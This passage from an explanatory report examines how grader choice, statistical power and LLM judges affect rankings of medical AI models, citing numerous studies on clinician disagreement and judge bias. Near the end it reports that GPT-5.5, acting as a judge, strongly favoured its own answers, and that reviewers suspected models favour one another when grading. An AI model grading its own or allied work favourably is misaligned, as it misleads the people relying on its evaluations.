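A split as uneven as 5 against 20 would rarely happen by chance, so there is good evidence that the change of grading helps B more than A, even though there is little evidence about which model is better under either rule. B's larger number of rejected answers that could gain a mark doesn't explain the difference. Comparing A's 5 out of 30 with B's 20 out of 38, as if they came from separate groups of questions, still gives a p-value below 0.01.

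These p-values come from the exact version of the test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against this version because it is too cautious. They calculated how often it would report a difference where none existed, across 9,595 scenarios. The rate averaged 2%, when it should have been close to 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. This lowers the three p-values to about 0.16, 0.17 and 0.002, without changing the conclusions.

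Some medical researchers already report rankings this cautiously. For *ClinEdge* (2026), a test based on difficult real cases, a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed every grade. The researchers compared the AI systems with exact McNemar tests and did not claim any ranking that the tests could not support.

### How many questions would be enough

A larger test could show whether B's 7-point lead is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for two models that answer the same questions:

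number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the gap between the models' scores, and d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold for the p-value, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the lenient scores, g is 0.07 and d is 0.25, which gives about 393 questions. Detecting the 8-point lead under strict scoring would take about 385. A test of about 400 questions, four times as many as in the example, would therefore be large enough for either gap.

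This calculation assumes that the true gap is as large as the observed one. If B's true lead were only 3.5 points, the researchers would need almost 1,600 questions. Kotawala recommends using the formula to judge whether a test is large enough, but warns that it can't show whether a particular ranking is true.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, gives an approximate formula for the smallest gap that a test can detect with a chosen power. With 100 questions and d at 25%, that gap is about 14 points. The leads of 7 and 8 points are well below this limit, while the 15-point difference in gains is just above it. The limit would be lower for two models that rarely disagreed, because fewer of the questions would add noise to the comparison.

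Many published rankings have the same problem. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between small models on a public leaderboard and found that 11 had too few questions for the observed gap. Those 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and none with a gap above 5. Another test had 12,032 questions, but four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were still too small. That rose to six after Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

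### Why models in the middle swap most easily

A small lead is easier to overturn, and models in the middle of a ranking often have close competitors above and below them. Models at either end can move in only one direction. This fits the results of Cahoon and colleagues, in which Kimi rose six places while the top and bottom of the ranking stayed stable.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much scores change when the graders change. In the main dataset, crowd workers and experts had compared the same pairs of answers from six models. The two groups often disagreed, and even on pairs where each group was unanimous, they chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Their choices still produced the same ranking of the six models, because most of the disagreements cancelled out.

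The six models' scores were also fairly far apart. Changing the group of graders shifted each model's score a little, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. From this, Jha estimated that two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping order. The chance that at least one model would change rank was 28% with six models. It would be 86% with ten models and over 99.9% with twenty, if the models were spread evenly across the same range of scores.

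By the same calculation, an 8-point lead like A's would disappear only about once in a thousand times, so the reversal in the 100-question example requires much more uneven grading than Jha observed. But Jha's graders chose which of two answers they preferred, and crediting alternative readings could affect models more unequally than that.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ranked 13 models by how often they gave harmful answers, from most to least often. They combined five sets of questions with scoring methods from five benchmarks, and every method scored the same answers. They excluded one method from the rankings because it labelled almost every answer unsafe and so showed little difference between the models. The safest model always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two of the least safe always ranked between 1st and 4th. Models in the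 middle moved the most. Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six positions.

Part of this pattern would appear whatever the models were like. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey that ranks 21 technical methods used in language models, tested how small random changes to the scores affected the ranks. Ranks were most stable at the top and bottom of the ranking and least stable in the middle, both with the real scores and with randomly assembled ones.

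Changing the questions has a similar effect to changing the grader. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on half of the questions in each of five benchmarks, choosing questions that did not seem to favour any one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order, but 31% to 47% of pairs that had been within one point of each other did. On four of the benchmarks, the rate for these close pairs was well above the rate when the half was chosen at random.

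### Why the scores can't show which credit was deserved

The lenient score adds v and f together, so it can't show how much of a gain came from valid alternatives. In the 100-question example, B scores 82 whether its 20 extra marks are all deserved or all mistakes. If A's 5 extra marks are all deserved, 75 of its answers are correct under some valid reading. B is then ahead of A if at least 14 of its 20 extra marks are deserved, and level with A at 13. At 12 or fewer B is behind, so eight mistakes by the grader would be enough to put the wrong model first.

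Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for model judges that choose the better of two answers. Many such judges favour longer, more elaborate answers. In the paper's statistical model, the judge's choice depends on an answer's quality plus a bonus for elaboration. If the quality of every elaborate answer were a little lower and the bonus higher by the same amount, the judge would make the same choices, so collecting more choices can't separate quality from the bonus. The researchers still learned nothing about the size of the bonus when they used 26 times as many comparisons from real judges.

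They suggest two ways to get the missing information. One is to show the judge a short and an elaborate version of the same content, so that any preference must come from the style. The other is to have trusted people label some of the answers. For the two models in the example, a reviewer would need to check only the 25 answers whose marks changed under lenient grading, because the 175 unchanged marks can't have caused the reversal.

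## Do researchers and clinicians grade the same answers differently?

Researchers and clinicians probably do grade the same answers differently, but there is little direct evidence. A direct test would have non-clinical researchers and practising clinicians grade the same chatbot answers, let the clinicians credit other valid readings, and rank the models separately by each group's marks. None of the studies below did all of this. The 100-question example shows that it is arithmetically possible for a different model to come first when clinicians replace researchers, but none of these studies shows this happening.

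The nearest evidence compares a clinician with an automatic grader, or compares clinicians with one another.

### An oncologist rechecks a program's marks

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The models read each patient's whole record and answered up to 21 set questions, such as which breast the tumour was in. A program, in place of a researcher, graded the replies strictly against 1,664 reference answers written by an oncologist.

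The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, got 1,586 answers right, or 95.3%. A medical oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers that the program had rejected.

| Oncologist's verdict | Answers | Accuracy if these also count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 96.2% |
| Wrong, but clinically insignificant | 15 | 97.1% |
| Wrong and clinically significant | 48 | – |

The oncologist overturned 19% of the rejections, reinstating 15 answers. Some of these may have been valid alternatives to the reference, while others may have matched it in words that the program failed to recognise. The oncologist reviewed only rejected answers, so the review could raise the score but not lower it.

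The regrading also covered only one model, so we can't tell whether the ranking would have changed, though the margins were small enough that it could have. Qwen3-30B was originally second with 95.1%, three or four answers behind Llama, and had about 82 rejected answers. If an oncologist had reinstated about 20 of those (24%), Qwen would have moved ahead of the regraded Llama. Such a reversal would mean little, because the differences among the top models were not statistically significant.

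On looser questions, a clinician would probably overturn more than 19% of a strict program's rejections. The prompts in this study listed the permitted answers, which made the models less likely to give the wrong kind of answer. Saukkoriipi and colleagues also dropped 242 of the 1,927 questions (12.6%) because the oncologist who wrote the reference answers gave different ones when labelling the records again two months later, without looking at the first labels. Some of these changes were probably slips, but the dropped questions must also have included many of those with more than one defensible answer.

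### Does experience make a grader stricter?

The available studies don't show that clinicians with more medical knowledge grade consistently more strictly or more leniently than those with less. Such a pattern might be expected if medical knowledge explained why clinicians and researchers grade differently.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that healthcare professionals, nearly all of them doctors, had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Three doctors compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT 3.5's and noted whether each contained a factual error.

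| Grader | Experience | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | Found an error in the centre's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert graded both sources the most harshly. But the doctor with four years of experience graded ChatGPT the most leniently, even more so than the doctor with one year. Each experience level had only one grader, so the differences could reflect personal habits as much as experience.

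Depending on the grader, 44%, 54% or 67% of ChatGPT's answers had no detected error. That 23-point range is much wider than the gaps between neighbouring models in most of the rankings discussed so far. The graders also agreed poorly about which answers contained errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders, was 0.486, and Krichevsky and colleagues treat anything below 0.667 as insufficient.

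One reason was that the graders sometimes counted missing information as an error. Two investigators who had not graded the answers picked out the most serious mistakes from each source. One of the centre's answers failed to mention that moxonidine, a blood pressure drug, might be causing a patient's depression. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. Any competent grader would reject the statement about tazobactam, but whether to reject the moxonidine answer depends on how complete an answer has to be. BRIE's questions have the same uncertainty.

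The three doctors still agreed almost perfectly about which source was better. They preferred the centre's answer on 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 questions. They differed greatly in strictness, but the gap in quality between the sources was even larger, so the order did not change. The preference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the graders recognised nearly every ChatGPT answer as machine-written and could have marked it down for that reason. The graders were also among the study's authors.

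In a study of inflammatory bowel disease, specialists graded answers more generously than other gastroenterologists did. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025) collected 25 common patient questions and obtained answers from ChatGPT-4 and two specialists. Twelve gastroenterologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Six were specialists with more than ten years of experience with the disease, and the other six worked in other areas of gastroenterology. The six specialists gave an average rating of 4.32, compared with 3.95 from the others. On accuracy alone, the averages were 4.44 and 3.96.

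These results contradict the paper's discussion, which describes the specialists as more critical and says that the non-specialists often gave higher scores. The numbers are more reliable than that description, but they come from only six people in each group. If two of the six specialists had marked everything one point higher, that would account for 0.33 of the 0.37-point difference.

The averages also combine the ratings of ChatGPT's answers with those of the human answers, so they show that the specialists were more generous overall but not whether they were especially generous to ChatGPT. Only that extra generosity could change which answers ranked higher. The ranking for the whole panel is also somewhat uncertain. De Cristofaro and colleagues report an overall average of 4.28 for ChatGPT and 4.05 for the human answers, but the scores in their table for the four separate criteria average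 about 4.13 for ChatGPT and 4.25 for the human answers.

In *Assessment of a Large Language Model's Responses to Questions and Cases*, a study of eye care, specialists and trainees rated answers written by a chatbot and by specialists in glaucoma and retinal disease. The two groups of graders gave different scores, but both rated the chatbot's answers as more accurate and more complete than the specialists' answers.

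### Two groups of physicians grade eleven models

The largest comparison between clinician graders comes from *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark in which changing the model judge altered some ranks. Before relying on model judges, the researchers had two groups of physicians grade the same answers. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of whom were residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45 physicians, who were more senior and included no residents.

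Both groups graded answers from 11 models to 250 cases. Physicians wrote 30 criteria for each case, such as whether the answer says when to call an ambulance, and the graders marked each criterion as met or not met. That gave 82,500 decisions per group. The senior physicians were slightly more lenient, marking 54.3% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% for the junior group.

The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called macro-F1. For the decision "met", it is calculated as:

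F1 = 2 × (criteria that both groups marked as met) / (criteria met according to group 1 + criteria met according to group 2)

They made the same calculation for "not met" and averaged the two scores to get the macro-F1. A macro-F1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and two groups grading by coin toss would score about 0.5. Across the 11 models, it ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 and averaged 0.772.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the groups gave the same mark on about 77% of decisions. The senior group alone accepted about 13% of the criteria, and the junior group alone about 10%. The totals differed by only 3.3 points because most of these disagreements cancelled out. Comparing only the totals would therefore hide disagreement on nearly a quarter of the decisions.

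The disagreements were spread unevenly across the models, which can change how they rank. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 on only 5% to 7% of cases for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, but on more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

One case concerned a patient with diabetes, high blood pressure, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude's answer correctly described the likely problems and warning signs, but the macro-F1 between the two groups' marks was only 0.253, compared with 0.921 for Grok's answer to the same case. Claude's figure is well below the coin-toss level, so one group must have accepted many criteria that the other rejected. The disputed criteria required specific instructions, such as warning the patient not to adjust the drugs on their own and stating when the symptoms become an emergency. Claude had given much of this advice only in general terms.

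*ClinConsensus* attributes the low agreement to answers like Claude's, which are broadly right but leave important details implicit. Some physicians gave credit for advice that a reader could infer, while others wanted it stated explicitly. If so, the clinicians differed in strictness, and this would affect less explicit models more than others.

Another possible explanation is that different numbers of physicians graded each model. Between 21 and 31 members of the senior group graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 graded each of the other seven, including five for Kimi and nine for Claude. If a few of those physicians had unusual standards, agreement would be low for the models they graded, regardless of the models' answers.

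*ClinConsensus* ranks the 11 models using grades from each of two model judges, but not from either group of physicians. We therefore don't know whether the junior and senior physicians would have ranked the models differently. A difference would also have been hard to interpret, because a model could rank lower just by getting stricter graders. In the German drug study, ChatGPT's score varied by 23 points depending on which doctor graded it. If three such doctors each graded a different model, one model could score far above another of equal quality.

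### Disagreement among graders with the same training

A gap between researchers' and clinicians' grades is informative only if it is larger than the differences within each group, which can be considerable even among people from the same specialty.

Yilmaz Bozok, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, had four surgeons with experience in breast cancer rate answers to 40 patient questions in Turkish. The answers came from ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the surgeons did not know which model had written which. These were their ratings for scientific accuracy, from 1 to 5:

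| Surgeon | ChatGPT (median) | Gemini (median) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | <0.001 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.032 |

Three surgeons rated ChatGPT as more accurate than Gemini, while the first surgeon saw no clear difference. The study would have reported a tie on accuracy if the first surgeon had been the only grader, and a decisive win for ChatGPT if only the second had graded the answers. The surgeons disagreed about the size of ChatGPT's lead, but none of the four significantly favoured Gemini on any measure.

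All four surgeons also rated ChatGPT higher on a combined measure of accuracy, clarity and freedom from unnecessary detail. Gemini's answers averaged 244 words and ChatGPT's 170, and every surgeon marked Gemini down for unnecessary detail. If the researchers had chosen to reward thoroughness instead, they might have found a smaller lead for ChatGPT or none.

Graders sometimes disagree with each other by more than the difference they are supposed to measure. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared two versions of AI systems on a research task about lung cancer. The two experts' average ratings for overall quality differed by 0.39 points between the versions, but their ratings of the same piece of work differed from each other by 0.67 points on average. Non-experts also graded the work, and they agreed with one another only slightly better than the experts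 did. With this much disagreement within each group, a gap between the experts' average and the non-experts' average would be weak evidence that expertise affects grading.

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) shows that agreement also depends on what graders are asked. Four physicians, averaging nearly 12 years of experience, rated health summaries written by a language model. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when graders' scores rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for relevance but −0.09 for whether the summary's reasoning was justifiable.

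The paper attributes this result to each physician having a personal threshold for what counts as justifiable. That is plausible, but a difference in strictness alone would not normally produce this result, because the researchers used a type of intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences between graders. If one physician had scored every summary exactly one point lower than another, their measured agreement would still have been perfect. A value near zero suggests that the physicians ordered the summaries differently, or that the summaries were too similar to tell apart. Different orderings would be more worrying for rankings than uniform strictness.

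A low kappa can also be misleading. In *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, experts rated the accuracy of several chatbots' answers about narrowed arteries. Their kappa was −0.006, although most answers received the top mark of "completely accurate". When nearly all marks are the same, graders would often agree by chance, so kappa can be close to zero even if they usually agree. For comprehensiveness, where the chatbots differed more, kappa was 0.208.

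Graders can interpret the same marking criteria differently. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, five emergency doctors assessed chatbots' answers to patients, including whether the answers gave their sources. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended its responses with "learn more", which some of the doctors took as a list of sources and others did not. The researchers had defined each survey question. They acknowledge that the doctors might still have read the questions differently, and that some might have graded more severely than others, but they did not investigate either possibility.

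### Why a gap would be hard to explain

Researchers and clinicians usually differ in medical knowledge, instructions and access to the reference answer. If a study found that clinicians gave a chatbot a much higher score than researchers did, that alone wouldn't show that medical training was the reason. Statisticians call this confounding, where two or more possible causes change together, so their effects can't be separated.

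In the invented example used to explain kappa, the researcher gave the chatbot 65% and the clinician gave it 80%. The gap could come from the grading instructions or from the clinician's medical knowledge, such as recognising two names for the same condition, and the two scores fit both explanations equally well. If the clinician had been told to match the reference answers and had then also given 65%, the instructions would explain the whole gap. If the clinician had still given 80%, medical knowledge would be the likely cause.

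Medical knowledge can also raise or lower marks, since it can lead a grader to accept an unexpected answer or reject one that matches the reference. If these effects were about equal, clinicians and researchers would give the same average score but disagree about many individual answers, much as the two groups in *ClinConsensus* did.

In some studies, the two groups rate different qualities, which makes their grades harder to compare. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 posts from an online forum where people put medical questions to doctors. The physicians rated medical accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople rated how trustworthy, easy to understand and easy to act on the answers were. If the groups had preferred different models, one model might simply have been more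 accurate and another easier to read.

Non-clinical graders also differ from one another. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people without clinical training chose the better of two answers to each of 120 health queries. Checking chatbot responses was part of their job, and the researchers gave them a one-page guide to the criteria. Their choices would reflect that experience and the guide as well as their lack of medical training.

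The grading criterion can make a large difference even when the graders stay the same. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), five clinicians assessed answers from Google's Gemini model and from a specialised health agent.

| What the clinicians assessed | Gemini | Health agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 86.0% | 87.3% | 0.707 |
| Clinical consistency | 93.3% | 92.1% | 0.661 |
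| Clinical significance | 73.8% | 96.4% | <0.001 |

The two systems showed no clear difference when graded on soundness, but a gap of almost 23 points when graded on clinical significance. The graders' training and professions were the same for both criteria. If researchers had graded one criterion and clinicians the other, the result could easily have looked like a disagreement between professions.

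Clinicians can also grade against a reference answer. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs* (2023), twelve physicians assessed the two models' answers to 66 clinical questions. For each question, they also received the interpretation that researchers had written for an earlier consultation report, and they judged whether the model's answer was similar to the report and would lead them to the same action. This was close to strict grading, because physicians would have had to reject a different answer even if they thought it was equally good.

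*ClinConsensus* shows how strictly clinicians can grade when they work from a list. Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the benchmark's cases, and a separate group of practising physicians graded them against the 30 criteria, giving credit only for what the list required. The average answer met only about 10 of the 30.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations* used six graders: three specialists, who averaged 19 years of experience, and three trainees, who averaged five. All six received the same written definitions and saw the same sample responses before grading. Different instructions therefore could not explain a difference between the two groups, but one unusually strict or lenient grader could, because each group had only three people.

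## Do language models grade like strict researchers or like clinicians?

Language models don't grade quite like strict researchers or clinicians. A model given a reference answer often rejects valid alternatives, as a strict researcher would, but it also overlooks errors that a clinician would penalise. Without a reference answer, its rankings can still differ from clinicians'. How harshly it grades depends on the task and on its instructions.

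### How a model judge works

To have a language model grade a chatbot's answer, a researcher writes a prompt containing the question, the answer and marking instructions. The prompt often includes a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. The model then writes a mark and sometimes a short explanation. The mark is usually in a fixed format so that a program can collect thousands of them.

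A single reference answer makes strict grading likely because the judge may have nothing else to check a reply against. In the heart-ultrasound example, a judge without the patient's record can't check whether the mitral valve leaks, so it will probably mark the valve answer wrong for differing from the reference. The researcher could instruct the judge to accept other valid readings, but the judge would still need the record to distinguish the true valve answer from the false one about a blood clot.

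On questions about general medical knowledge, however, a model judge can draw on what it learned in training. It could recognise a good answer that the reference doesn't mention, as a clinician can.

### Judges and doctors mark Polish exam answers

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with medical experts. The researchers removed the options from multiple-choice exam questions and had four models answer in their own words. Six medical experts each marked 200 answers as correct or wrong. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the same answers under matching guidelines, and both could see the reference answer.

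The researchers dropped faulty questions and all the marks from one expert, who had disagreed with the others on a shared set of control answers. That left 743 answers. The judge accepted 270 (36%) and the experts accepted 220 (30%), and the kappa for their agreement was 0.649. The judge and the experts therefore disagreed on about 116 answers. The judge alone accepted about 83 of those and the experts alone about 33, so the judge was more lenient overall.

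To find out what caused such disagreements, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had disagreed with seven other model judges, all of which had given the same mark. The physician set aside three because the official answer was out of date, and labelled the features of the other 71 that might explain the disagreement. These were the most common (an answer could have more than one):

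| Feature of the answer | Answers | Only the expert accepted it | Only the judges accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under another valid reading | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less detailed than the reference | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Error in unnecessary extra material | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Medical term that does not exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Misspelt or miswritten medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The language model judges mostly checked whether the reply contained the expected answer. They rejected replies that lacked it, even those that answered the question as worded, and tended to ignore other mistakes in replies that included it. The experts were more willing to accept another reading of the question, but they penalised errors anywhere in the reply.

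Removing the answer options created most of the alternative readings. Three of the questions had originally asked which statement in a list was false. Without the list, the models made up their own false statements, which was reasonable given the new wording but could not match the answer key.

The table includes only answers on which the expert and the judges disagreed. If both accepted a valid alternative, it never reached the senior physician, so the 19 out of 20 doesn't mean that judges reject 95% of valid alternatives. Thirteen of the 20 were graded by the expert whose marks the researchers had dropped from the main comparison. The other experts accepted all seven remaining valid alternatives, which fits the pattern, but seven is a small number. The evidence on extra material is stronger because the other experts graded all 14 of those answers.

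Both habits could affect a ranking. Suppose one chatbot gives the correct valve finding from the May scan, and another gives the correct ejection fraction but adds that the scan showed a blood clot. A judge that checks for the reference answer would probably fail the first and pass the second, while a cardiologist might do the opposite. Lasik and colleagues used their judge to score 21 models on the open questions, and three of about the same size got between 45.5% and 46.5%. A small difference in how the judge graded their answers could easily reorder those three.

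### Judges without a reference answer

Removing the reference answer doesn't make model judges agree with clinicians. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, with three general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, on 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 US physicians saw two answers to a question from their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. They chose the better one on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, or called them about equal.

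The physicians rated OpenEvidence highest on all five measures. On accuracy, its win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The difference was −1.5 points for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini, and −21.1 for GPT-5.5, which ranked last.

The three general models then acted as judges of the same pairs of answers. They generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the others. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

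tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Four systems make six pairs. Suppose a judge ranks OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, but reverses the order of the other three. The three pairs that include OpenEvidence are in the same order and the other three are reversed, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0.

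The table shows each judge's tau, averaged over the five measures, and the number of pairs it implies if there were no ties.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three judges combined | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

The example also shows that tau can't be negative on any measure where the judge and the physicians choose the same winner. GPT-5.5's average tau was negative, so it must have chosen a different winner from the physicians on at least one of the five measures. It strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The three judges' combined ranking agreed with the physicians less well than Gemini's or Claude's did alone.

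Tau probably makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart on accuracy in the physicians' ranking. A judge that swapped them would have a tau a third of a point lower, even though the difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's last place was much clearer, because it came last on every measure in the physicians' rankings.

The physicians didn't agree closely with one another either, with a kappa of 0.09 for verifiability and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other measures. Feng and colleagues call the higher values "moderate to high", but they are only fair on Landis and Koch's scale. No judge could agree closely with all the physicians when they differed this much.

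The judges' ratings also showed larger differences between the systems than the physicians' ratings did, and Feng and colleagues call this overconfidence. The prompt's instruction to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers" may be part of the cause. Physicians used ties freely, rating Claude and Gemini about equal on accuracy in roughly 45% of comparisons.

### Two studies that disagree about OpenEvidence

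None of the researchers in that study is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped design the data collection, supplied the questions from its own platform, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and about half of these had OpenEvidence accounts. To limit bias, the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, and the statistician didn't know which system was which. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was larger among physicians with accounts (33.8 points) than among those without (22.6), but both groups ranked it first.

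A study from NYU Langone Health, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, found that general models did better than OpenEvidence. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, who led the NYU work, said the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and institution required.

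Both studies included real questions from doctors and had physicians grade the answers, but they differed in most other ways.

| | Feng and colleagues | NYU Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Doctors using OpenEvidence | Doctors using NYU's own GPT system |
| Number of questions | 620 | 100 |
| Graders | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched by specialty | 12 physicians |
| Method | Choose the better of two answers | Rate each answer from 1 to 4 |
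| General models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Highest rated | OpenEvidence | Gemini |

In the NYU study, the three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4, and OpenEvidence averaged 3.24, according to Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a report for the German news site heise. The general models also led on most individual questions, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. NYU's reviewers often commented that OpenEvidence left out clinical content, but the physicians in the other study rated it the most complete of the four systems.

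Grading alone can't explain the conflict, because the two studies also used different questions. Doctors may bring different problems to a medical search tool than to a general chatbot, and each study drew its questions from users of the kind of system that won in that study. The studies also tested different versions of some models. To separate these causes, researchers would need to have both groups of physicians grade the same answers.

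The two studies' HealthBench results come a little closer to comparing AI graders with physicians. HealthBench is a public set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In the NYU study, a panel of three AI models graded answers to 500 HealthBench items. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100, and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five measures.

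The model judges can't fully explain this reversal, because NYU's physicians also preferred the general models on the real questions. The two studies differed in their choice of HealthBench questions, model versions and grading method, any of which may have contributed. The judges may have contributed too, as the NYU study's peer reviewers suspected that general models had seen the benchmark's answers in training and would favour one another when grading.

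### A judge's strictness changes with the task

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found that the gap between model judges' scores and physicians' scores varies too much to correct by adding a fixed number of points. They collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models, mostly in earlier studies. They then had several model judges score the same answers with the original rubrics.

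Claude Opus 4.6 was the harshest of the three commercial judges on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average score of 71% where physicians gave 88%. On emergency department cases, it was the most lenient of the three, averaging 82% against the physicians' 78%. Both tasks used the same 0-to-5 scale, which gives full marks if the correct diagnosis is on the list. Adding the 17-point gap from the journal cases to Claude's emergency scores would have made them far too generous.

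The other judges were inconsistent across the two sets of cases. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three on the journal cases, but its scores were 15 points below the physicians' on a set of diagnostic reasoning cases with a 19-point rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' average score on the reasoning cases but scored the journal cases 11 points too low.

A judge that is equally harsh on every model usually preserves their order, so these gaps alone don't mean the rankings are wrong. A judge that favours its own answers is more of a problem. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues found no consistent self-preference in the four tasks where they tested for it. The judges in Buckley's study used detailed rubrics, which may limit the effect of stylistic preferences, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

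Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores to make it grade more like physicians, and called the result PrecepTron. Training used between 2 and 46 cases per task, though each case could have many scored answers. For example, the reasoning task had 93 scored answers from two cases.

| Task | Agreement with physicians before training | After training | Agreement between physicians |
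|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Management decisions | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency cases | 87% | 91% | 88% |

Two scores count as agreeing if they differ by at most one point on the 0-to-5 scale for the journal and emergency cases, or by at most 10% of the maximum score for the other tasks. Agreement rose on all five tasks, but on the emergency cases kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The version of kappa the researchers used gives much more weight to large differences, so it can fall even when a judge makes fewer errors, if the remaining ones are larger. Putting five scored examples in the prompt worked less reliably than training, and on the consultation notes it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

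PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. But Buckley and colleagues point out that PrecepTron learns a particular panel's preferences, including its biases. If the panel rejected valid alternatives, a judge trained on its marks would probably reject them too. Training on clinicians who accept them might produce a more flexible judge, but Buckley and colleagues didn't test this.

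Rubrics can also explicitly give credit for alternatives. Under one rubric in the collection, a plan for which medical tests to order earns 2 points if it matches the reference or suitably extends it, and 1 point if it differs but is reasonable. The researchers left this task out of the judge experiments because nearly all the physicians' scores were high, so it remains unclear how well a model judge would apply such a rule.

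### Same mark, different reason

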